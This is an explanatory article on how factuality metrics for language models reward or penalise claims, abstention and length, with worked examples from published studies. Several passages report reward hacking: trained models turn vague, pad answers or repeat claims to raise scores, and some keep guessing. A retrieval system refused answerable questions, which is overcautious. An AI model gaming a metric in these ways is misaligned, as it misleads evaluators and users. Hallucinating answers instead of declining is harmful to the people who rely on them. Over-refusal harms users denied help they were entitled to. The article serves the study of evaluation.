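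Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, used essentially the same score to train the somewhat newer Llama 3.1 8B. Each claim earns 1 − ε points if true and loses ε points if false, with ε set to 0.6. This is Piché and colleagues' score with ρ* = ε, multiplied by 1 − ρ*, so it ranks answers the same way.

CURE also applies the claim-by-claim rule directly. The model lists its claims with a confidence for each, the system drops those below 0.8, and the model writes its answer from the rest. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%. Most of that gain came from earlier stages, which included teaching the model to state better confidences and brought accuracy to 64.7%. The last stage, training on the per-claim score, added 1.2 points on biographies, 0.4 on the LongFact benchmark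 and 1.9 on FactBench.

Liu and Wang also varied ε from 0 to 1 and found the best combinations of accuracy and recall at 0.6. At 1.0 the model became too cautious and its recall fell. At that setting a true claim earns nothing and a false one still loses a point, so making claims cannot increase the reward.

### Long answers and small claims

The new score has no upper limit. At a target of 0.8, adding 40 obviously true claims raises C's score from 0 to 40. At a target of 0.5, an answer of 1,000 obvious truths scores the same as 125 biographies like B combined, so it could dominate the average for a whole test.

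Piché and colleagues limited answers to four sentences, which kept this problem small. Even so, one ReSearch biography of the country singer Vince Gill twice mentions his soulful voice and versatile guitar playing. An evaluator that doesn't remove duplicates would award points for both mentions, and Amatya and colleagues report that VeriScore credits repeated claims. Liu and Wang give a reward of −1 to any output that fails a relevance check, because the model might otherwise earn points for true statements that don't address the question.

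The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several splitters on the same biographies. One splitter found 42.3 claims per biography that were made in the original sentences, and another found 20.0. In *WildClaims* (2025), two methods applied to the same chatbot conversations found 30.3 and 10.4 claims per conversation.

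A splitter that cuts every claim in two doubles every score. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes scores from different papers impossible to compare. Uneven splitting can change the ranking. With a target of 0.8, splitting each true claim in two but leaving false ones whole would raise B's score from 5 to 14 and C's from 0 to 32, putting C ahead. B would still have the higher average accuracy, 0.95 to C's 0.89.

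Mistakes by the checker also affect the score more. When a checker rejects a true claim, the answer loses the point it should have earned and receives the penalty too, for a total loss of 1 + λ. That is 2 points at a target of 0.5, 5 points at 0.8 and 10 points at 0.9. If a checker rejects one true claim in ten, even a claim that is certainly true has only a 90% chance of passing, so at a target of 0.9 its expected score is zero.

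Real checkers can be much worse than that. Amatya and colleagues found that passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. A strict target therefore requires an evidence source that covers nearly everything a good answer might mention.

This score also gives every claim equal weight, as average accuracy does. Unless the evaluator weights claims by importance, a wrong middle name loses as many points as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

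### Fewer errors, but less detail

A vague claim is more likely to be true than a specific one and earns the same point. For example, a model might be 60% sure that someone was born in 1957 and 95% sure that they were born in the 1950s. With a target of 0.8, the year has an expected score of −1 and the decade 0.75.

In that case the vaguer claim is better, and Piché and colleagues give an example where it helped. The original Mistral model dated the Battle of Delaware Bay to May 1652 and placed it in the Anglo-Dutch Wars. After ReSearch and DPO, the model began with a less detailed but more accurate sentence saying that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War. Its next three sentences made further claims, including that the Continental Army won and that the battle was a pivotal moment in the war.

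The score gives more points to a vague claim than to a specific one, even when the specific one is reliable. If the model is 90% sure of the year and 99% sure of the decade, stating the year earns 0.5 points on average and stating the decade earns 0.95. With unlimited space, the model could state both and earn both amounts. If it has only four sentences, it scores higher by filling them with vague claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) avoids this problem with a rule that picks the most specific version of each claim that clears a confidence threshold.

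The models in Piché and colleagues' study did become vaguer. Llama 2 70B rated how detailed the biographies were. The original Llama 2 7B got average ratings between 5.8 and 6.3, depending on how well known the people were. The RLOO control got 4.5 to 5.1, and the ReSearch RLOO model, which had the highest score in the results table, got only 2.5 to 2.9. Counts of named entities, such as people and places, showed the same pattern, and the ReSearch RLOO model included about half as many as the original.

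The biographies of Vince Gill illustrate the ratings. The original model gave a year and state of birth, the names of two works and a total for Gill's awards. The ReSearch DPO model called Gill "a highly respected and accomplished country musician" and continued in that style for four sentences.

The ReSearch RLOO model made about four times as many true claims as the control, but each one tended to be less informative. The score does not account for this, which weakens the comparison between 6.24 and 1.50.

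Rewriting the biographies can also remove true details. In one example, the first draft wrongly credited the engineer Vannevar Bush with work on the Harvard Mark I computer but correctly mentioned his 1945 essay "As We May Think". The second draft left out both and called him a pioneer of computer networks. The model's own estimate of the score rose from 4.73 to 9.48.

### Invented people and events

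Piché and colleagues also tested the models on 30 invented names for each task, where the right response is always to decline. All three ReSearch versions of Llama 2 declined to answer about every invented person. The SFT version also declined for every invented historical event, but the RLOO version declined for only 33% of them and the DPO version for 20%. The RLOO control declined for 90%.

Piché and colleagues suggest that the DPO and RLOO versions may have over-optimized the score, which encourages less detailed claims when a model is unsure. The way ReSearch estimates probabilities could explain how. A model asked repeatedly about a battle that never took place may say each time that it was a significant event and a turning point. Because these statements agree, the self-consistency check can give them a high probability, although a checker with access to the facts would reject them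 all. The formula would give such an answer a negative score if the probabilities were right, but in training the model had only its own estimates.

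## How should a model be scored when it declines a question?

The effect of declining is easiest to see on short questions with a single right answer, where a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Suppose a test has 100 such questions. A model is 95% sure of each answer on 40 of them, 60% sure on another 20 and 10% sure on the other 40, and it is right at those rates. The table shows its expected results if it answers everything or declines the questions it is less sure about.

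| Questions the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | Share not answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The 60 it is at least 60% sure of | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| The 40 it is 95% sure of | 38 | 2 | 60 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |

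The three measures treat declined questions as the three earlier rules treat empty answers. Overall accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, counts declining as a failure. It is highest when the model answers everything, even though only four of the last 40 answers are correct. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves declined questions out, so it rises as the model declines more. The share of questions not answered wrongly counts declining as a success, so it is highest for a model that never answers.

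These measures can rank real models in opposite orders. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the open model Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with the same Wikipedia passages supplied to each version. A version taught to decline questions beyond its knowledge was right on 75.9% of the questions it attempted and avoided a wrong answer on 84.1% of all questions. A version rewarded only for correct answers scored 73.5% on both measures. The version taught to decline scored higher on both, but the published figures imply that it declined about a third of the questions, so it answered only about 50% of all questions correctly, against 73.5% for the other version.

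Zhang and colleagues call the share of questions not answered wrongly "truthfulness". Because declining raises it, they consider it alongside other measures. One is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score with an error penalty of 1. On that measure, the version that hardly ever declined scored 47.1, compared with 34.1 for the cautious version. The cautious version would score higher if the penalty were above about 2.2.

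### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong marking

Most tests of language models report overall accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still make things up. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or declining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining whenever p is above zero.

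The proof holds whatever the model believes about the question, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of being correct. For example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of being correct, so under right-or-wrong marking even a random guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

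A search engine doesn't remove the model's incentive to guess, since guessing still helps its score whenever the search finds nothing useful. Much more knowledge wouldn't either, because some questions have no answer that anyone could look up.

In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* a revised version of their earlier paper, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers ran the test once with the plain questions and once with an added instruction to always make a best guess.

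| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it attempted, and o4-mini on about 21%. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher overall accuracy too.

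The table also shows that the instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about 62 more questions in every hundred but get only about six more right. Roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct, so a penalty of just over a tenth of a point per error would have been enough to make declining the better choice.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks from four leaderboards as of mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong marking is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, in which a software fix either passes its tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so admitting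 ignorance may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some broader collections include tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. But the ten were prominent, and developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model. The researchers argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They also theorize that learning to predict text, even error-free text, leads models to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

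### Penalties before language models

Penalizing errors is a much older idea. In 1970 C. K. Chow published an analysis of when an automatic recognition system should refuse to classify an input. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites it as the source of the rule that a system should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties.

Suppose that, compared with a correct answer, an error costs e and a refusal costs r. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p)e, so the system should answer if

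(1 − p)e < r, or p > 1 − r/e

In Piché and colleagues' scoring, r is 1 and e is 1 + λ, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is again the target accuracy ρ*.

Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE in the United States. A small penalty is enough to discourage blind guessing. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a random guess is worth 1/5 − (4/5)(1/4) = 0 points on average, though a student who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

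The size of the penalty also determines which of the four strategies in the invented example scores best. With λ = 1, answering all 100 questions earns 54 − 46 = 8 points, answering the 60 surer ones earns 40, answering only the 40 surest earns 36, and answering none earns 0. With λ = 4, the same strategies earn −130, 10, 30 and 0. At each penalty, the best strategy answers exactly the questions above the threshold, which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 4.

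### Stating the penalty in the question

Students in those exams know the marking scheme before they start, but language models are usually not given one. An evaluator who applies a penalty for wrong answers afterwards is scoring the model against a confidence threshold it was not given, and a model that guessed, as it would on an ordinary exam, will score badly.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt includes the scoring rules for errors and for declining to answer. With a closed rubric, the prompt contains only the question. They want open rubrics in existing benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, as well as in special tests of hallucination.

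The prompt can describe the scoring in either of two ways. It can say that errors lose points and declining earns nothing, or that errors earn nothing and declining earns partial credit, t. The two are equivalent, as a short calculation shows:

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for declining | 1 | t | 0 |
| Subtract t | 1 − t | 0 | −t |
| Divide by 1 − t | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |

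Subtracting the same number from every score, or dividing every score by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher expected score. A credit of t for declining therefore creates the same incentives as an error penalty of t/(1 − t), so t is another name for ρ*. If declining earns 0.75, the equivalent penalty is 3, and in both cases the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

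The researchers preferred the version with credit because it is simpler to understand, and a small test with penalties suggested similar results. Readers should still check which scale a paper uses. With t = 0.9, a model that always declines gets 0.9 on the credit scale and 0 on the penalty scale. A model that averages −1 on the penalty scale gets 0.8 on the credit scale, so it looks nearly as good as the first model when scored with credit but far worse when scored with penalties.

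If the prompt states the threshold, one model could also score best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it declines. If the threshold is secret, a model that declines often will score best at some thresholds and one that rarely declines will score best at others, and no model will be best at all of them unless it is always right.

### The experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of late 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.

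In this consistency check, the model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first one; otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

Each score below is an average per question. When the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule, the columns for λ = 0 and λ = 1 use the same answers and differ only in that rule.

| Model | Check | Unstated, λ = 0 | Unstated, λ = 1 | Stated, λ = 0 | Stated, λ = 1 |
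|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

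The "Unstated, λ = 0" column is ordinary overall accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the check. Subtracting the λ = 1 score from the λ = 0 score gives the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. With the check, GPT-5 gave seven fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

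When the prompt states the scoring rule, the check raises every score in the table, including accuracy. But the accuracy gains, such as Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73, have a different cause. The check works by declining, so it can't be used when the prompt tells the model never to decline. The researchers replaced it there with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers, so the accuracy column measures the benefit of having two answers to choose from.

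In the table, a penalty of 1 favors the check even when models aren't told about the penalty. GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.28 with the check. Stating the penalty mainly helps models that don't use the check. Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.22 when it is told the rules, and adding the check then raises it by only 0.04.

The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The check improved the scores here too. As a rough guide, if we rescore the answers to the plain questions with a penalty of 3, Gemini 3 Pro gets about −0.13 without the check and 0.34 with it, and GPT-5 gets about −0.8 without it and 0 with it.

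Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. This suggests the models responded to the stakes, but not nearly enough. The experiment doesn't show which of the four models is best, because the researchers used default settings and didn't equalize costs.

### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Independent tests have been less encouraging. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they could decline to answer and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and these rates hardly changed as the penalty grew.

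That lowers scores a lot when the penalty for a wrong answer is high. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers every question and gets a tenth of them wrong scores 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 per question. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none, and they propose including the penalty in training.

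Their results don't necessarily contradict those from SimpleQA, because models may find it easier to notice that they don't know an obscure fact than to notice a mistake in a calculation. The prompt's wording also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that had worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, the model declined more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and in the main experiment it declined clearly more often as the threshold rose.

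A model can also decline more often without adjusting to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold also made the models decline slightly less often.

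These models may have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right. To rule that out, the study gave each model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct (70%, for example), and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so their decisions barely depended on how the probability compared with the threshold.

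Much larger models respond better to a stated threshold. On a similar set of questions, none of the four final small models declined detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, while the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment generally did. Still, a poor score under an open rubric can mean that a model lacks knowledge, misjudges its own confidence or doesn't apply the rule. To find out which, an evaluator should test several thresholds and check whether the model's decisions are consistent. A model that declines a question at 0.5 and answers it at 0.9 can't be following the rule, unless its confidence changed in between. One of the small models made decisions on up to 40% of questions that no fixed set of confidences could explain.

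### Objections to open rubrics

People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model might learn to decline sensibly when a prompt states a 75% threshold but keep guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics better resemble real use, but they argue that people also guess more in exams than in everyday life, and that a model can learn the same distinction only if it can recognize exams. Their argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test whether practice with stated thresholds makes a model more careful in ordinary conversation.

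The right penalty also depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't attach numbers. The researchers argue that this is why the prompt should state the penalty. Graders can then mark answers objectively, even if the number was arbitrary or random, and developers don't have to agree on how serious each kind of error is. The researchers concede that a test with a stated penalty doesn't measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. A test with a suitable hidden penalty for each question could measure that, but someone would have to set the penalties.

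Correct, wrong and declined are also too few categories. A model can say "probably 1957", give only the decade, or ask what the user meant, and some errors are much worse than others. The preprint calls the three categories a "false trichotomy" but defends them as better than just correct and wrong, because they allow "I don't know".

The scheme is weakest on long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that counting the errors instead would be natural. Under their suggested rule, one wrong date makes a whole biography fail, as in all-or-nothing grading. Scoring each claim, as Piché and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

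### Retrieval systems scored with a penalty of 4

An evaluator can also apply a penalty without telling anyone, to measure how a product behaves as sold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) did this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. Companies use these systems to answer questions from their own files.

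The researchers gave three commercial systems the same 1,000 documents, one for each question in a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and asked every question three times. They scored the replies with an error penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time.

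For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as "canaries". A system that relies on its documents should decline to answer a canary, so any answer lost 4 points, even if it was correct.

| System | Overall accuracy | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions | Canaries answered | Score (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
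| Gemini | 0.968 | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 0.286 | 16.0% | 34.0% | exempt | −1.933 |

The three retrieval systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they declined. Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, and OpenAI had the highest penalized score. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between Gemini and OpenAI narrowly missed statistical significance, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai was far from significant.

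The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last of the three on the penalized score. It was too cautious for this test, declining 289 times when the answer was in the documents. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no citations. An error penalty doesn't apply to refusals, but each unnecessary one loses the point a correct answer would have earned. The prompts weren't quite equal, since only the other two systems were explicitly told to decline when the documents didn't help.

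Do Rosario and colleagues also rescored the results with other penalties and found OpenAI first at every setting from 1 to 9. Part of that result comes from the canary rule and not from the error penalty. They report how many canary answers were factually correct (33 for Gemini and six for each of the others), so we can undo the rule and give those answers the usual 1 point:

| System | λ = 1, published | λ = 1, without canary rule | λ = 4, published | λ = 4, without canary rule | λ = 9, published | λ = 9, without canary rule |
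|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

Without the rule, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 4, the gap between Gemini and OpenAI shrinks by about two thirds. At a penalty of 9, Gemini stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai instead of falling behind it.

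Whether the rule is fair depends on what the system is for. Someone who wants to know a public fact loses nothing if the model answers correctly from its training data instead of a document. A company that asks about its own contracts has more reason to worry, because a model that answers when the documents don't contain the answer would have no training data about them to draw on and would probably make something up. The researchers expect this but didn't test it, because all their questions were about public facts.

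## Does combining precision with recall fix the ranking?

Average accuracy ignores whatever an answer leaves out. The per-claim score gives an answer one point less for each fact it omits, but any other true claim would earn the same point. The standard measure of omissions is recall, the share of expected facts that an answer contains. In a search engine test, someone can count all the relevant documents and see how many the search found. Nobody can list all the expected facts for an open request like "What is known about the Antarctic Treaty?", because there are thousands of true statements about the treaty and the right selection depends on who is asking. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* calls it infeasible to define the complete set of expected facts for such text.

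Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, replaced the list with a number. The evaluator picks K, the number of supported claims that a user is assumed to want, and any K supported claims count as full recall:

precision = S/T

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. If precision is 1 and recall is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.525 but the harmonic mean is only 0.095, so a very short answer scores low even if everything in it is correct.

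Substituting the first two lines into the third gives a simpler form:

F1@K = 2S/(T + K) if S is at most K

F1@K = 2S/(T + S) if S is K or more

This kind of recall only counts claims, so an answer with 20 minor facts gets the same recall as one with the 20 most important facts. *Beyond Precision* replaces K with a list of retrieved facts, weighted by importance.

### Scoring the five biographies

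The table gives F1@K for the five answers about the chemist at several values of K.

| Answer | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 64 | K = 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 true, 0 false) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B (9 true, 1 false) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| C (32 true, 8 false) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| D (declines) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (0 true, 10 false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

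With K = 20, the one-sentence answer A drops from first place to third, which fixes the most obvious fault of average accuracy. C comes first because it has more than 20 true claims and therefore full recall, while B has only nine.

The order of A, B and C depends on K. At K = 1, every answer with a true claim has full recall, and the ranking is the same as under average accuracy. B leads from K = 2 to K = 10, and C leads from K = 11 upwards. Choosing K therefore requires a judgment about the reader, as choosing the target accuracy ρ* does in the per-claim score, but K reflects how much the reader wants to know, not how much an error would hurt. The journalist who checks every lead and the person pasting text into an obituary might both want 20 facts, and F1@20 would rank C first for both, despite its eight errors.

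### What an error costs

Suppose an answer has fewer than K true claims, and the model could add one that is true with probability p. The expected score changes from 2S/(T + K) to 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1), which is an increase if

p > S/(T + K)

The right-hand side is half the answer's current F1@K. With K = 20, it is about 5% for A and 30% for B. It can't exceed 50%, because neither T nor K is smaller than S. So until an answer has K true claims, any added claim that is more likely to be true than false raises its expected score, and so do many that are probably false. If K is 20, the model from earlier, whose five available claims are each at least 60% likely to be true, should make all five to raise its expected score. It should also add a sixth that has a 20% chance of being true.

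In terms of the per-claim score, the error penalty λ is at most 1 while an answer has fewer than K true claims, and it jumps once the answer has K. For example, when K = 20 and an answer has two errors, offsetting a third error takes less than one additional true claim if the answer has 19, but ten if it has 20.

Once an answer has K true claims, its score depends only on precision. Answers with 20 true claims out of 25, 32 out of 40 and 800 out of 1,000 all score 0.89 at K = 20. This stops a very long answer from getting an enormous score, as it can when every true claim earns a point. But it also brings back the moving standard of average accuracy. Another claim raises C's expected score only if it is at least about 80% likely to be true, which is C's current accuracy. Padding also still works, since adding 40 obvious truths would raise C's score from 0.89 to 0.95.

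Under F1@K, declining always scores 0, the same as an answer consisting of ten fabrications, so it never scores higher than an attempt. The same is true of right-or-wrong marking of short questions. An evaluator who cares about invented biographies has to measure declining separately. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports refusals and F1@32 in separate columns for its long-answer test.

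### Thirteen models and two values of K

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark and an automatic checker to go with the score. The benchmark, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, half about concepts and half about particular objects, such as the ghost orchid. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which the researchers wanted to be "specific and niche" to bring out errors.

The checker, SAFE, splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, then runs a series of Google searches on each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. On 16,011 claims from the biographies in the original FActScore study, SAFE agreed with the human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

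In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM-2 families, and the larger ones generally did better. They scored the models with K = 64, the median number of claims in the models' answers, and with K = 178, the largest number in any answer.

Newer models have since replaced all 13, but their results illustrate the effect of K. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both settings, with 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. These averages imply that GPT-4 Turbo made a little over 90 supported claims per answer and Haiku just under 40. At a K of about 10, both would have had nearly full recall, and Haiku would probably have scored higher.

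Wei and colleagues note that the ranking is "relatively stable" once K is large enough, but this stability does not show that a large K is right. The ranking is stable because, when K is much larger than T, 2S/(T + K) is close to 2S/K, so the score ranks answers by their number of true claims and false ones hardly matter. At K = 178, an answer with 60 true and 60 false claims scores 0.40, the same as an answer with 45 true claims and no errors.

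The same trade-off appears in Bang and colleagues' own test, in which models write paragraph-length answers on Wikipedia topics. Claude 3 Haiku ranked second of 13 models on precision but fifth on F1@32, behind three models that had lower precision but wrote more.

### VeriScore's stricter definition of a claim

If every supported claim brings an answer closer to K, what counts as a claim matters a good deal. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts nearly everything, including "3.2 is a number". From a sentence about Longwood House, SAFE produced separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If an evaluator accepts all four, that sentence counts four times towards full recall.

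VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The extractor skips advice, opinions and fiction. It also reads the surrounding sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name without the separate rewriting step that SAFE needs. Annotators who compared the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

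Counting repeated or vague claims can inflate recall. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and counted 39 problems, mostly repetition and vagueness. Recall at K = 64 would be 0.89 if all 57 claims were supported, but 0.28 if only 18 of them deserved to count.

VeriScore reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Amatya and colleagues show that VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims in a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers.

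Song and colleagues also set K separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. This is more sensible than using 64 for everything, but readers still have to watch for differences in length. Over six kinds of prompt, an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 and a newer one 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter answers, which averaged about nine sentences, compared with 16 for the older version. They warn that F1@K penalizes short, direct answers when other models add a lot of extra information, and say it is debatable whether longer answers are always better.

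### K depends on which models are compared

The median of the models' own answers measures how much models write, which may not be how much users want. If every model started writing twice as many claims, K would double, and an unchanged answer might drop from full recall to half.

To measure the effect of K, Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for biographies, using the K that each of several groups of models would have produced. They kept the answers and the verdicts on each claim fixed. FactGRPO and FAITH are among the training methods they compared.

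| Version | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 23 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The lowest K came from a group of 12 models that included five variants of FAITH, whose very short answers pulled the median down to five and made every other model look more complete. The highest K came from a single model scored alone. From the lowest K to the highest, the original model's score fell by 0.11, although its answers were identical. On the Alpaca-Fact requests, it fell from 0.684 to 0.574 as K rose from 7 to 24.

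The order of the methods hardly changed, so a ranking within one study can hold even when K is arbitrary. Comparing scores from different studies is much riskier. Small differences within a study can also depend on K. At K = 20, FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant lead over the original model on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. Adding one more training run to the group raised K to 23, and the lead was no longer significant. The study kept K at 20.

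F1@K did handle FAITH sensibly. Despite having the highest average accuracy on biographies, it came last at every K.

Fixing K in advance removes the dependence on other models, but someone still has to choose it. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models with this score, uses K = 100. When Amatya and colleagues tested the FactAlign model, its answers averaged about 45 claims. An answer of that length can't score above 0.62 at K = 100, even if every claim is true.

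*Beyond Precision* calls such targets brittle, because the right number of facts depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the person needs to know. Even a separate K for each kind of prompt would set the same target for a biography of a minor footballer as for one of Napoleon.

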